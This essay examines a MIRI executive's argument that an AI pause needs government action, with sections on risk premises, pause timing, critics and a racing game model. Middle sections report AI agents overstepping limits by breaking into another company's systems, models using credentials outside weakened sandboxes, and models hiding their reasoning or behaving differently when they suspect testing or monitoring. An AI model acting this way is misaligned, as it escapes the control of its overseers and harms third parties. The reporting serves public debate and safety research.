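# The claim by MIRI's chief executive that pausing AI development requires government intervention

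## What Malo Bourgon told Lusa

Malo Bourgon is the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. In an interview published on 4 July 2026, he told Alexandra Luís of the Portuguese news agency Lusa that a pause in AI development "may make sense" soon and that companies cannot manage one alone. He argued that governments could make a pause happen because the most powerful systems depend on enormous data centres and on chips that very few firms can produce.

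Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A pause temporarily stops the development of more capable frontier models, while people keep using existing ones. A slowdown reduces the pace of development without stopping it. A halt stops development with no set end. The distinctions matter because Bourgon, his institute and Lusa's editors do not always use the same word.

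### The argument in his order

ECO published Lusa's article as *Abrandar IA é possível com intervenção dos governos* ("Slowing AI is possible with government intervention"). The reporter asked whether a pause made sense, as many had argued, and gave the AI company Anthropic as an example. That slightly overstated Anthropic's position. In June the company had written that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, which is a weaker claim than saying a pause makes sense. MIRI quoted Anthropic's sentence with approval in its mid-2026 newsletter.

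Bourgon began his answer by saying that companies are developing a technology they admit they do not fully understand, and that it is more accurate to say they grow AI systems than that they build or program them. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each instruction and can go back and read it. A modern AI model is a neural network, a large collection of numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers by trial and error, a little at a time, until the outputs improve. Engineers write the procedure that makes the adjustments, but nobody writes the numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the model behaves as it does. Bourgon said that people understand the training process, but not what it produces, how the resulting system works, or what values and drives it has. He said this leads to a range of unintended and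 worrying behaviour.

He conceded that current models "are not so powerful". But each new version is more powerful than the last, and the companies themselves talk about wishing they could slow down. The article cites Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who had said in Davos that a pause might be good for safety and coordination.

Even if AI companies would like to slow down, Bourgon said, their incentives lead each one to see no advantage in pausing alone. He called this a classic coordination problem, in which everyone would be better off acting together but each has reason not to act alone. He therefore thinks entities such as governments need to step in. He wants them to prevent a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. He said this could lead to human extinction.

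Bourgon connects that danger above all with superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. He counts persuasion and strategy among the relevant abilities, along with mathematics and engineering. He also imagines a wider gap than the definition requires. In May 2026 he made much the same case in English on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* He told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that comparing superintelligence to an Einstein in every field understates the gap, which he thought of as closer to that between a person and a mouse or an ant.

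Bourgon told Lusa that whether a pause is needed now is "a difficult question". He said it is very hard to predict when progress will become dangerous, and when a race to build the most powerful system will turn into a race to be the first to lose control of one. He did not expect an obvious moment when everyone would know that the point of no return had arrived, and he saw this as a reason to start discussing serious proposals early.

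Bourgon then turned to how governments might pause AI development. Training a powerful model takes a data centre that uses as much energy as a small city, or sometimes a small country, and runs for many months. The chips come essentially from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and the machines that make them come from a single company in the Netherlands. With enough political will, he said, countries could jointly restrict who may train models above a certain scale.

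"Scale" here refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count these in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. As a rough guide:

training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of running time

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would carry out about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days of uninterrupted work at full speed, though real training runs fall well short of full speed. A developer who wants a total of that size needs many chips or a lot of time. The argument is that both are hard to hide, which is why Bourgon looks to hardware and buildings as the place where a government could exert control.

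Bourgon ended by comparing restrictions on AI training with efforts to control nuclear weapons. Restricting training would require a high level of international coordination, and he did not want to "pretend" that it would be anything but an enormous challenge. But he thought it might be easier in one respect than some of what countries have done about nuclear arms. Uranium can be dug out of the ground, and enriching it, though difficult, is in his view far simpler than making the machines that produce advanced chips.

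### His words and the agency's

The strongest version of the claim, that a pause is possible only with government intervention, comes from the opening sentence of Lusa's article, where the agency paraphrases Bourgon. In the direct quotations he makes the slightly weaker claim that companies cannot do it alone and that entities such as governments need to help. The headline makes a different claim, that slowing down can work if governments take part. Proving that government intervention is necessary would mean showing that companies will not stop by themselves or by agreement with one another, while the headline's claim requires evidence that governments have something to control and that controlling it would hold back frontier AI development.

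"Cannot do it alone" leaves room for a deal among the leading developers, and Greenberg had asked Bourgon about that possibility on Clearer Thinking. Bourgon replied that a deal would help if Chinese companies joined as well as American ones. But he saw many signs that the companies did not believe they could make it work, and he understood that competition law might treat it as collusion, so governments would have to act in any case. He also wanted something more durable than the goodwill of private firms, and argued that solving coordination problems is "what governments are designed to do". Lusa's "only" therefore summarizes his view fairly, though the agency chose the word.

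The article paraphrases Bourgon in two other statements. One is the remark about Hassabis, although Bourgon had used the same example in May, when he added that Hassabis saw no use in stopping while his competitors raced ahead. The other is that Bourgon considers a pause possible but difficult in several respects, which the quotations that follow support.

The quotations also need some care because they show signs of translation from English. In Lusa's text, Bourgon says that three companies "produce" the chips, then that one company manufactures them. In his May version, which resolves the inconsistency, three companies *design* the chips and TSMC manufactures 90% of them. The Portuguese article also uses *formação*, a word for educating or training people, where he evidently meant training models. These problems don't change the argument, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any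 single word, including "slow" or "pause". The restriction he describes would, in his words, slow the advance of the frontier and curb the creation of ever more capable models, which could mean a slowdown or a pause depending on how strict the limit was.

### What he left open

Bourgon did not tell Lusa how long a pause should last, what event should trigger it, which governments would have to take part or how much training would be too much. The lack of a trigger follows from his argument, since he doubts that anyone will recognise the moment when it comes. He seems to have left out the other details because the news interview was short, as he had given several of them six weeks earlier.

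On Clearer Thinking, Bourgon named the United States and China as the two governments that matter most. They would agree to stop certain kinds of research and training, then bring in their allies and the countries in their spheres of influence. He agreed with Greenberg that existing models would stay in use, and he did not object to today's chatbots, self-driving cars or AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. On how much training to allow, he referred to a draft international agreement that MIRI published in November 2025, which sets a numerical limit. He said the agreement between governments would hold until people had a "radically better understanding" of the technology and of how to build it safely.

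### Europe and human values

Lusa drew two more articles from the interview. The headline of one attributes to Bourgon the view that we do not know how to train AI in a way that guarantees human values. He explained his reasoning in his May interview, where he described a series of problems, beginning with whether developers can train a system to have the objectives they intend and verify that they have succeeded. Even if they can, they still have to know which objectives to choose. And if one company gets all of this right, another may build a superintelligence that lacks those values, while the first company holds a degree of power that nobody has agreed to give it. Bourgon doubts that "controlling" a superintelligence is even a coherent aim. He hopes instead to give it goals compatible with human flourishing, and he thinks that present methods mostly mask the bad behaviour that developers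 happen to notice. On this account, a pause would allow more time to work on a problem that companies do not yet know how to solve.

The other article, Luís (2026), *Será difícil para Europa competir na fronteira da IA*, reported Bourgon's judgement that Europe will find it difficult to compete at the frontier. Not all European leaders agree. Boursorama's *IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report from November, covers a summit in Dublin at which Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, told the heads of the EU's governments that Europe had all the technology and talent it needed to lead, but lacked speed, funding and close coordination. Mistral makes the continent's most advanced models, yet the same report describes a race that the United States and China dominate. Mistral had also declined to join the calls for a slowdown that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made during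 2026, which it regarded as an American tactic to protect a lead. That suspicion is a problem for Bourgon's plan, which needs a broad coalition, because countries that are behind may think a pause would keep them there.

### Bourgon and his institute

Bourgon grew up in Ontario and studied engineering and computer science at the University of Guelph. He joined MIRI in 2012, shortly after finishing a master's degree in engineering. *Malo Bourgon*, a short profile from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists his posts at MIRI as program management analyst, chief operating officer, and then chief executive. MIRI announced his appointment as chief executive in October 2023.

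Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first goal was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call AI alignment, research into making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend. It focused on the field's mathematical foundations from 2013, and on a programme with more engineering from 2017. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then its head and now its president, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

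After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI changed strategy in 2023 and publicly explained the change at the start of 2024. Policy and public communication would now probably take priority over research. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. They had also found that politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than expected, particularly after the release of ChatGPT. The new policy goal was an agreement among major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One colleague dissented on record, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and that persuading decision-makers at the AI companies would achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for regulation.

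### A cautious answer from an institute that wants a halt

"May make sense" sounds mild compared with that goal. In a newsletter shortly before the Lusa interview, MIRI described its work as informing policymakers and the public about "the need for a global halt". It had just published an opinion article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, urging the US government to lead one. Its researchers had compared four ways governments might respond to advancing AI and judged that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. In August, Soares called for an international ban on building superintelligence while scientific understanding is anywhere near its present level, in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Superinteligência fora de controle pode ser mais perigosa que arma nuclear* (2026). He compared the situation to a bus heading for a cliff, where the sensible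 thing is to stop the bus before debating the exact odds of surviving the fall.

Bourgon had been similarly careful at a November 2025 hearing of the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. The transcript, *Evidence* (2025), records a member asking him whether preventing the worst case required a moratorium on development. He did not answer yes or no, but distinguished current applications, many of which he would regulate like any other new technology, from the most advanced systems still to come. For those future systems, he said, one actor slowing down does little to stop another from building something dangerous, so the best chance lies in agreeing with international partners on which frontiers not to push.

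Bourgon most likely holds MIRI's view and presents it in the form his listener can most easily accept. In May, when he had more time, he said explicitly that he asks policymakers for international agreements to "pause building ever more capable general AI systems", and called this the most reasonable path. His answer to Lusa also fits well with a fallback in MIRI's 2024 strategy, which says that governments not yet willing to impose a moratorium should at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development if they later decide they must. Someone who wants that switch can call the timing a difficult question and still press for talks to begin at once.

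The two positions still differ over the word "pause", which suggests a stop with a foreseeable end. An agreement that lasts until scientists understand AI radically better has no end date and might run for decades, so it is a halt in the sense defined above.

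## Why pause, and how anyone would know when

Whether a stop is temporary or open-ended, it needs a reason. Bourgon gave his in pieces, some to Lusa and some on Clearer Thinking. Put together, they make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers understand the training process but not the systems that come out of it.
2. Each new generation of systems is more capable than the last.
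3. Systems capable enough to escape human control could cause human extinction.
4. No clear signal will mark the last moment at which stopping is still safe.
5. Therefore governments should start serious planning for a pause early, before anyone can prove that they need one.

The conclusion is about planning. To support stopping today, one also has to believe that the danger is close, and Bourgon would not give Lusa a firm view on that. Much of the disagreement among people who share his worries is about how close the danger is.

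### What training leaves behind

Training keeps whatever internal machinery happens to produce good outputs, whether or not anyone intended it. In May, Bourgon gave the example of early language models, which had learned only to predict the next word of a text but were reasonably good at working out what a Python program would print. Nobody had put a Python interpreter into them. The training text contained programs together with their output, and something like a small interpreter helped the models predict what came next. Greenberg added that researchers had found regions inside a model that become active when a story involves anger or disgust, and that intervening on those regions changed the model's behaviour, although nobody had tried to give it anything resembling emotions.

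If abilities can arise this way, aims can too. Soares told Exame that AI systems learn tendencies rather than follow instructions. In training they solve hundreds of millions of hard problems and pick up whatever tendencies help. Seizing resources and cheating both help, so a model may learn a general habit of doing them, even when they don't help with the task at hand. He compared this to the human liking for tasty food, which evolved and persists even when the food is bad for us.

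Many different aims would lead to the same good behaviour during training. A developer who sees only the behaviour can't tell which one the model has learned, and may find out only when the model faces a situation that training didn't cover. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a small example. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. The team then trained it to write poetry. It stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote horrible poems about racism.

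A much larger failure came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated without permission, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Soares attributes this to learned tendencies, since some of the agents went ahead after noting that the attack was not what their developers intended. The economics blog Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test. The two readings are compatible, and both support the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. The incident is weaker evidence that a system could resist people determined to shut it down, which the extinction argument requires.

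People disagree about how little is understood about modern AI systems. Soares told Exame that literally nobody, including their makers, understands what happens inside them. That now looks too strong, because interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, made progress during 2026. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, are mostly understandable. He estimated that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

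These results make the research problem look more tractable than many people had assumed. Researchers still can't use them to determine a model's aims, because knowing what each part responds to is far from knowing how millions of parts combine into a plan. Soares calls interpretability work heroic, but says it struggles to bring the field back to the point where he once thought it would start. When he began working on alignment, he expected the problem to be hard even for researchers who knew exactly what was happening in an AI's mind.

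### From rising ability to extinction

The claim that each generation is more capable than the last has the most direct support. In a post marking a year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on the subject, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recall that AI agents learned to automate software tasks lasting hours in 2025, and that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model with the hacking ability of a nation state. (So8res is the name Soares uses on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for many years.)

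Several researchers expect AI development to speed up as AI does more of the work of improving AI. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, starts from a November report by the evaluation organisation METR on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. He roughly estimates that, if nobody slows development, superintelligence is about as likely to arrive before early 2028 as after.

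The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) reads the same trend differently. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* argues that only two forces drive AI forward, the steady improvement of computer chips and a huge rise in investment, and that progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for spending. On that view, the trend could break whenever investors lose confidence. But the account leaves out improvements in method, which automated research would speed up if Jurkovic is right.

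Greater ability does not by itself make an AI system deadly. Soares told Exame that the real problem is indifference to people, not the hatred they tend to imagine. He pictures systems that think a thousand times faster than people, make a million copies of themselves and run a fully automated economy. Whatever such systems wanted, more resources would probably help them get it, and he expects that people, who need those resources to live, would lose the competition. He thinks the systems could overcome human resistance relatively easily. Their main obstacle would be becoming self-sufficient, since they would need a supply chain that works without human labour, and an obvious way to get one is to help people automate the economy.

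Each of these steps is a conjecture about systems that do not exist, so the available numbers measure opinion. Bourgon said in May that on some days he would put the chance of things going very badly at 75% or more, and on optimistic days at 25%. He does not spend much time refining the figure, because he thinks anything near double digits is unacceptable when all of civilisation is at stake. Nobody, he said, would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Noahpinion cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of thousands of AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction or something similarly bad was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The average was between 15% and 20%. The typical researcher is therefore far less pessimistic than MIRI, but still gives a number close to the level Bourgon considers unacceptable.

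### No alarm to wait for

If developers had a reliable test for dangerous systems, governments could wait for a model to fail it. Some recent results look reassuring. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security, an online computer security magazine, reported the test results that month in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Testers ran the model in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that they had deliberately weakened. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. This large improvement counts against the idea that bad behaviour must grow with ability.

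However, the new model was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour during a test is less informative if the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested.

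The same difficulty arose with Astra, an OpenAI model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, testers found that Astra recognised tests about half the time. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a log called the chain of thought, and developers read it for signs of bad intent. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its log, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

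The UK institute found a similar pattern across the field. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A clean result from a future model may therefore be weaker evidence than one is today, just when governments would most want to rely on it. These findings do not mean that current models are hiding dangerous plans.

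A warning may also be slow to reach anyone outside the company. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents were already breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, the company said little in public until the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that matters were worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and his colleagues are campaigners and tell the story as campaigners, but the sequence matters for Bourgon's argument because a government waiting for this signal would have received it about two months late.

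If hostile or indifferent AI systems first need factories and supply chains that run without people, as in Soares's story, the danger should leave large, visible signs. He could plausibly reply that people would be building the factories themselves and that the signs would look like ordinary economic success. In that case, the main problem may be agreeing on what the signs mean, rather than seeing them.

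### Too early or too late

Without a reliable alarm, choosing when to pause becomes a decision under uncertainty. A government that stops too early gives up some benefits for nothing. If it stops too late, it may have no further decisions to make. A simple model shows how the two mistakes weigh against each other. Let

- *B* be the benefit of one more month of frontier development,
- *h* be the chance that the point of no return falls within that month,
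- *L* be the loss if it does, and
- *r* be the share of that risk which a pause removes for good, as opposed to postponing it.

A month's pause is then worthwhile if

*r* × *h* × *L* > *B*

An estimate from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, can illustrate this. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. Spread evenly over twelve months, that is about 2.8% a month. If half of those cases ended in disaster, *h* would be roughly 1.4%, or 1 in 72. A pause that removed all the risk would then be worthwhile if the disaster were more than 72 times as bad as losing a month of progress. If the pause removed only a tenth of the risk, the disaster would have to be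 more than 720 times as bad.

Almost anyone would say that human extinction is more than 720 times as bad as a month's delay. On Christiano's numbers, the case for pausing therefore depends on *h* and *r* rather than on fine judgements about how much AI progress is worth. Someone who thinks *h* is practically zero will see only drawbacks in a pause. *r* depends on what people do with the time. If they solve nothing during a year's pause, they will face the same danger when they resume.

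The model leaves out the delay between deciding to pause and actually pausing. If an international agreement takes two years to negotiate and implement, governments have to act on their estimate of the danger two years ahead, and that estimate is poor. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. On those figures, a government that stopped frontier development at the end of 2027 would have a one-in-four chance of being too late for that milestone, which is itself short of superintelligence, and a one-in-four chance of being at least 18 years early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027 or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

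Planning makes sense under this kind of uncertainty because its downsides are small compared with those of either mistake. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, reach a similar conclusion from a more hopeful starting point. They work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that generally wants faster innovation, and they say nobody should take slowing AI lightly, given what AI could do for medicine and the labour supply. But they still want the US government to take "low-regret" steps now, meaning steps that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

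### Geoffrey Irving's case for slowing now

Irving thinks governments should do more than plan. In a 2026 interview he said the useful answer was for them to slow AI now, though the careful answer was that they should have done so some time in the past. He expects full superintelligence in two to three years, but says it could take 10 to 20 and hopes it does.

Irving does not share MIRI's despair about technical solutions. He says the leading companies all have roughly the same plan. They train models to have good character, use increasingly capable models to help supervise and train the next ones, and watch closely for signs of deception. Irving thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. People can usually judge whether such models' work is good and correct their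 mistakes. Past that point, models will increasingly supply the feedback that shapes their successors, and he expects this to change how training behaves. The Sparrow story is one reason he does not trust good behaviour to carry over to more capable models.

He also points out that when an experiment meant to make a model more capable fails, the developers get a weak model, notice, and try again, but a serious enough failure of alignment may not allow a second try.

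Irving distinguishes three levels of government action. The first is building defences against biological attacks, hacking and manipulation, which any country can do on its own. The second is imposing a pause of at least a few months just before a particularly dangerous training run, so that developers can move people and computing power from capability work to safety. Developers could also use that time to switch to safer training methods that are, say, two to ten times slower, which no company in a race would choose. The third and most ambitious is a longer slowdown or pause that several countries coordinate. He wants governments to attempt all three and see how far they get.

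This partly answers the question of what *r* might be. Some of the gain would come from methods that developers could already use if they had the time. How much risk these methods would remove is unknown, and Irving has founded a research organisation, Resolution, partly to find out.

### Is the risk speculative?

Some critics reject the premise that superhuman AI could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale, so the timing of a pause hardly matters to them. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this objection after Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of a pause. IGP recalled that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had called in 2023 for a pause before runaway AI destroyed humanity. Three years later, IGP wrote, AI is more capable and more widely used, "yet humans are still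 around". IGP says most people who predicted extinction have retreated to predicting the end of all human jobs, while unemployment remains at 4.3%. It also disputes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same, would lead to an autonomous and all-powerful machine.

MIRI, at least, has not retreated. Three safe years don't settle much either, because Bourgon agrees that the models of those years were not powerful enough to be a threat, so both sides would have predicted that people would survive them. IGP's doubts about self-improvement are more serious. A slower and more gradual rise in ability would give people time to notice and correct problems, which would weaken the case for stopping in advance.

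Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, objects to both the term "artificial intelligence" and talk of an AI apocalypse. In a November 2026 interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, published in Portuguese as IHU's *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), he called the apocalypse theory the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. Tiempo Antena's *Luciano Floridi cuestiona el término inteligencia artificial y desmonta el relato apocalíptico* (2026) summarises his argument that the term began seventy years ago as a slogan for raising research money and leads people to ask about artificial minds. He describes today's systems as agents that do "a fantastic job" without being intelligent, and argues that alarm about an apocalypse distracts from the real problems of ethics and governance. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le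 paure vere sono chi controlla cosa"* (2026), he identifies these problems as who controls what, data and the environmental impact.

The distinction between agency and intelligence weakens Bourgon's argument less than it first appears to. Bourgon often describes what systems can do, including persuading people and planning, without using the word "intelligence". Floridi grants in Scienza in rete's *L’intelligenza artificiale come progetto umano* that AI has wide scope to operate autonomously. MIRI fears an agent that pursues the wrong goal very effectively, whether or not it counts as intelligent.

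In May, Bourgon responded to the charge that self-interest drives the alarm. He knows of no other industry that tried to attract investors by saying its product might kill everyone. The heads of the leading companies also said such things before they ran those companies, and public talk of extinction invites the regulation that the companies' lobbyists now work hard to avoid. This is a fair defense of their sincerity, but a sincere fear can still be wrong, and a company may still benefit from it.

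Floridi makes a better point in the same Italian interview when he complains that some people who "believe in" AI hold views too abstract to refute. This matters because, in the formula above, even a very small *h* will justify almost anything if *L* is large enough, so an argument for a pause needs evidence that *h* is not very small. Parts of Bourgon's argument can be tested against evidence. If training tends to produce unwanted aims, unwanted behaviour should keep appearing in new forms as models improve, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. If developers can train such behaviour away, it should become rarer, as it did in Anthropic's sandbox test, where it fell from 39% to 3.1%. No one can yet observe how a system behaves once people can no longer correct it.

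In Perfil's *Luciano Floridi*, Floridi concludes from his view that people should not try to slow AI down but should adopt it intelligently and critically. He had said much the same in May to the Italian Catholic newspaper Avvenire, in *Il filosofo Floridi* (2026), though in answer to a question about vulnerable people in a society obsessed with efficiency. His example was a hospital that uses AI to save hours of paperwork and should spend those hours on patients. This is good advice about existing AI, which Bourgon would also leave in use, but it does not address the systems Bourgon wants to prevent.

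Other sceptics accept more of the premise. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, is on the United Nations' 40-member expert panel on AI, whose preliminary report in July acknowledged the danger of losing control of the technology. But in elDiarioAR's *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA*, he says that apocalyptic thinking is itself a problem, perhaps a bigger one than the technical limits of today's software.

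### Benefits forgone, and a pause that never ends

In an essay, wolajacy accepts that the risk is real but argues for taking it. Never building superintelligence would, in wolajacy's view, be worse than "even a moderate existential risk", and the present may be humanity's best chance to build it. wolajacy argues that investment in AI attracts more investment and that investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest. Progress would then depend on slow improvements in chips, and restarting would be hard.

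*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar worry based on legal precedents. Governments have banned human cloning and the editing of heritable human genes, and it is unclear whether they will ever lift those bans. The essay expresses uncertainty about the merits of a brief pause, but argues that there is a considerable chance that any pause society managed to impose would become an indefinite ban.

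Bourgon says the loss of benefits troubles him. He thinks that superintelligence, done right, would be the best thing humanity could do for its future, and he expects a pause to mean losing some benefits well before the dangerous stage. But he argues that people must survive to enjoy them. Irving adds that the short-term loss is smaller than people think, because society has barely learned to use the models it already has. He believes that even if all new training stopped for ten years, people would keep getting more out of existing models and the economy would keep growing. He admits that stronger models would do more, but he would accept that trade-off.

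Neither reply addresses the risk that a pause becomes permanent. If never building superintelligence were as bad as a catastrophe, a pause would make sense only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than it raised the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Most people would consider extinction worse, since it kills everyone alive, whereas people in a world without superintelligence carry on with their lives. In an essay, wolajacy resists that comparison with the line "if no one builds it, everyone dies", presumably because people will go on dying of causes that superintelligence might have cured. A reader who finds that persuasive should want a much higher estimate of the risk before supporting a pause.

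The objection is a bigger problem for MIRI than for Irving. MIRI's agreement is open-ended, unlike a pause of a few months before a dangerous training run, so its supporters would need to say how much understanding would be enough to end it.

### Saving the pause for later

Other critics agree that a pause will probably be necessary but want to save it for when it would do the most good. They argue that society may get only one chance, because if governments pause now and nothing terrible seems to have been close, the public may turn against all AI safety measures. Researchers also learn most about alignment by studying the most capable models, so an early pause would leave them working on weaker systems that may not have the problems that matter. In the formula, a later pause would have a higher *r*.

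This position is reasonable if people can recognise the right stage when it arrives, but the evidence on tests and monitoring gives little reason to think they can. Stopping also takes time, and development would continue at its fastest in the meantime. Supporters of an early pause add that one pause could make later ones easier, because people would have seen that pausing is possible.

Christiano also gives a security reason for pausing. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, he thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. A late pause would therefore begin when the most dangerous technology already existed and was poorly guarded. He wants developers to pause the improvement of frontier AI methods until security and alignment are ready, and to focus on those two things in the meantime.

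One way to handle the disagreement is to prepare now and decide later. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for any change of pace at the time. People who disagree about when to pause can all sign such a request, and it is also consistent with Bourgon's answer to Lusa.

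Jurkovic doubts that there is time for this. He argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment, there is a substantial chance that avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or drastic slowdown within six to twelve months of November 2026. He does not expect the federal government to act that quickly unless there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. His main hopes are California and the AI companies. He wants campaigners to press the companies to pause without government involvement, which Bourgon says they cannot do.

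## Why companies do not stop on their own

Whether Jurkovic or Bourgon is right about this depends on how a company weighs the danger against what it would lose to its rivals. A simple two-player game makes that trade-off explicit and helps work out when a government would have to step in.

### A game with two companies

Two companies are equally advanced, and each chooses whether to pause or to race. Let

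- *L* be the gain from leading, which a company receives if it races while its rival pauses,
- *F* be the cost of falling behind, which it pays if it pauses while its rival races,
- *D* be the loss from a catastrophe, as the company itself counts it, and
- *p0*, *p1* and *p2* be the probability of catastrophe when neither company, one company or both companies race.

(In the earlier formula for timing a pause, *L* stood for a loss. Here it is a gain.) The company can then expect one of four results:

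| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | −*p0* × *D* | −*F* − *p1* × *D* |
| Company races | *L* − *p1* × *D* | −*p2* × *D* |

If the rival is racing, a company that pauses pays *F* and lowers the probability of catastrophe from *p2* to *p1*. It therefore pauses alone only if

(*p2* − *p1*) × *D* > *F*

If the rival has paused, a company that does the same gives up *L* and lowers the probability from *p1* to *p0*. It joins the pause only if

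(*p1* − *p0*) × *D* > *L*

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on *D*. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that *L* and *F* are both 20, and that the probability of catastrophe is 1% if neither company races, 9% if one does and 10% if both do. The first company to race then adds 8 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and the second adds only 1.

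| Company | Rival | Result if *D* = 1,000 | Result if *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | −10 | −2 |
| Races | Pauses | −70 | +2 |
| Pauses | Races | −110 | −38 |
| Races | Races | −100 | −20 |

At *D* = 1,000, each company does best by matching its rival. Racing is better if the rival races (−100 versus −110), and pausing is better if the rival pauses (−10 versus −70). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither company would want to cheat on a joint pause, so only doubt about the other keeps them racing. Trustworthy verification, meaning a reliable way for each to check that the other has stopped, could therefore be enough for both to pause. A company doesn't even need to be certain, because pausing is the better bet if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above one in seven.

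At *D* = 200, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up at −20, although both would have preferred the −2 of a joint pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and verification doesn't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival has stopped still gains by racing. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing racing. A penalty of more than 4 would hold a company to a joint pause, and a penalty of more than 18 would make it pause even if its rival raced.

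The border between the two cases is at *D* = 250. Just above it, a company would need to be very confident that its rival would pause too. At *D* = 300, for example, it would have to be about 81% sure. It would pause alone only if *D* were above 2,000.

Bourgon's "classic coordination problem" can describe either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but only the prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement. In an assurance game, a private inspector whom both companies trusted might be enough, so governments are not logically necessary. Whether they are necessary in practice depends on which game the companies are playing and whether they can arrange inspections and penalties among themselves.

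There is reason to expect *D* to be too low, because it includes only the losses the company counts, and most of the people a catastrophe would kill are not its owners, staff or customers. Two companies can therefore both prefer to race even when a government that counted everyone's losses would want both to stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between developers, treats this uncounted harm as one of three things that push companies towards racing, along with impatience for future rewards and the contest for the prize itself.

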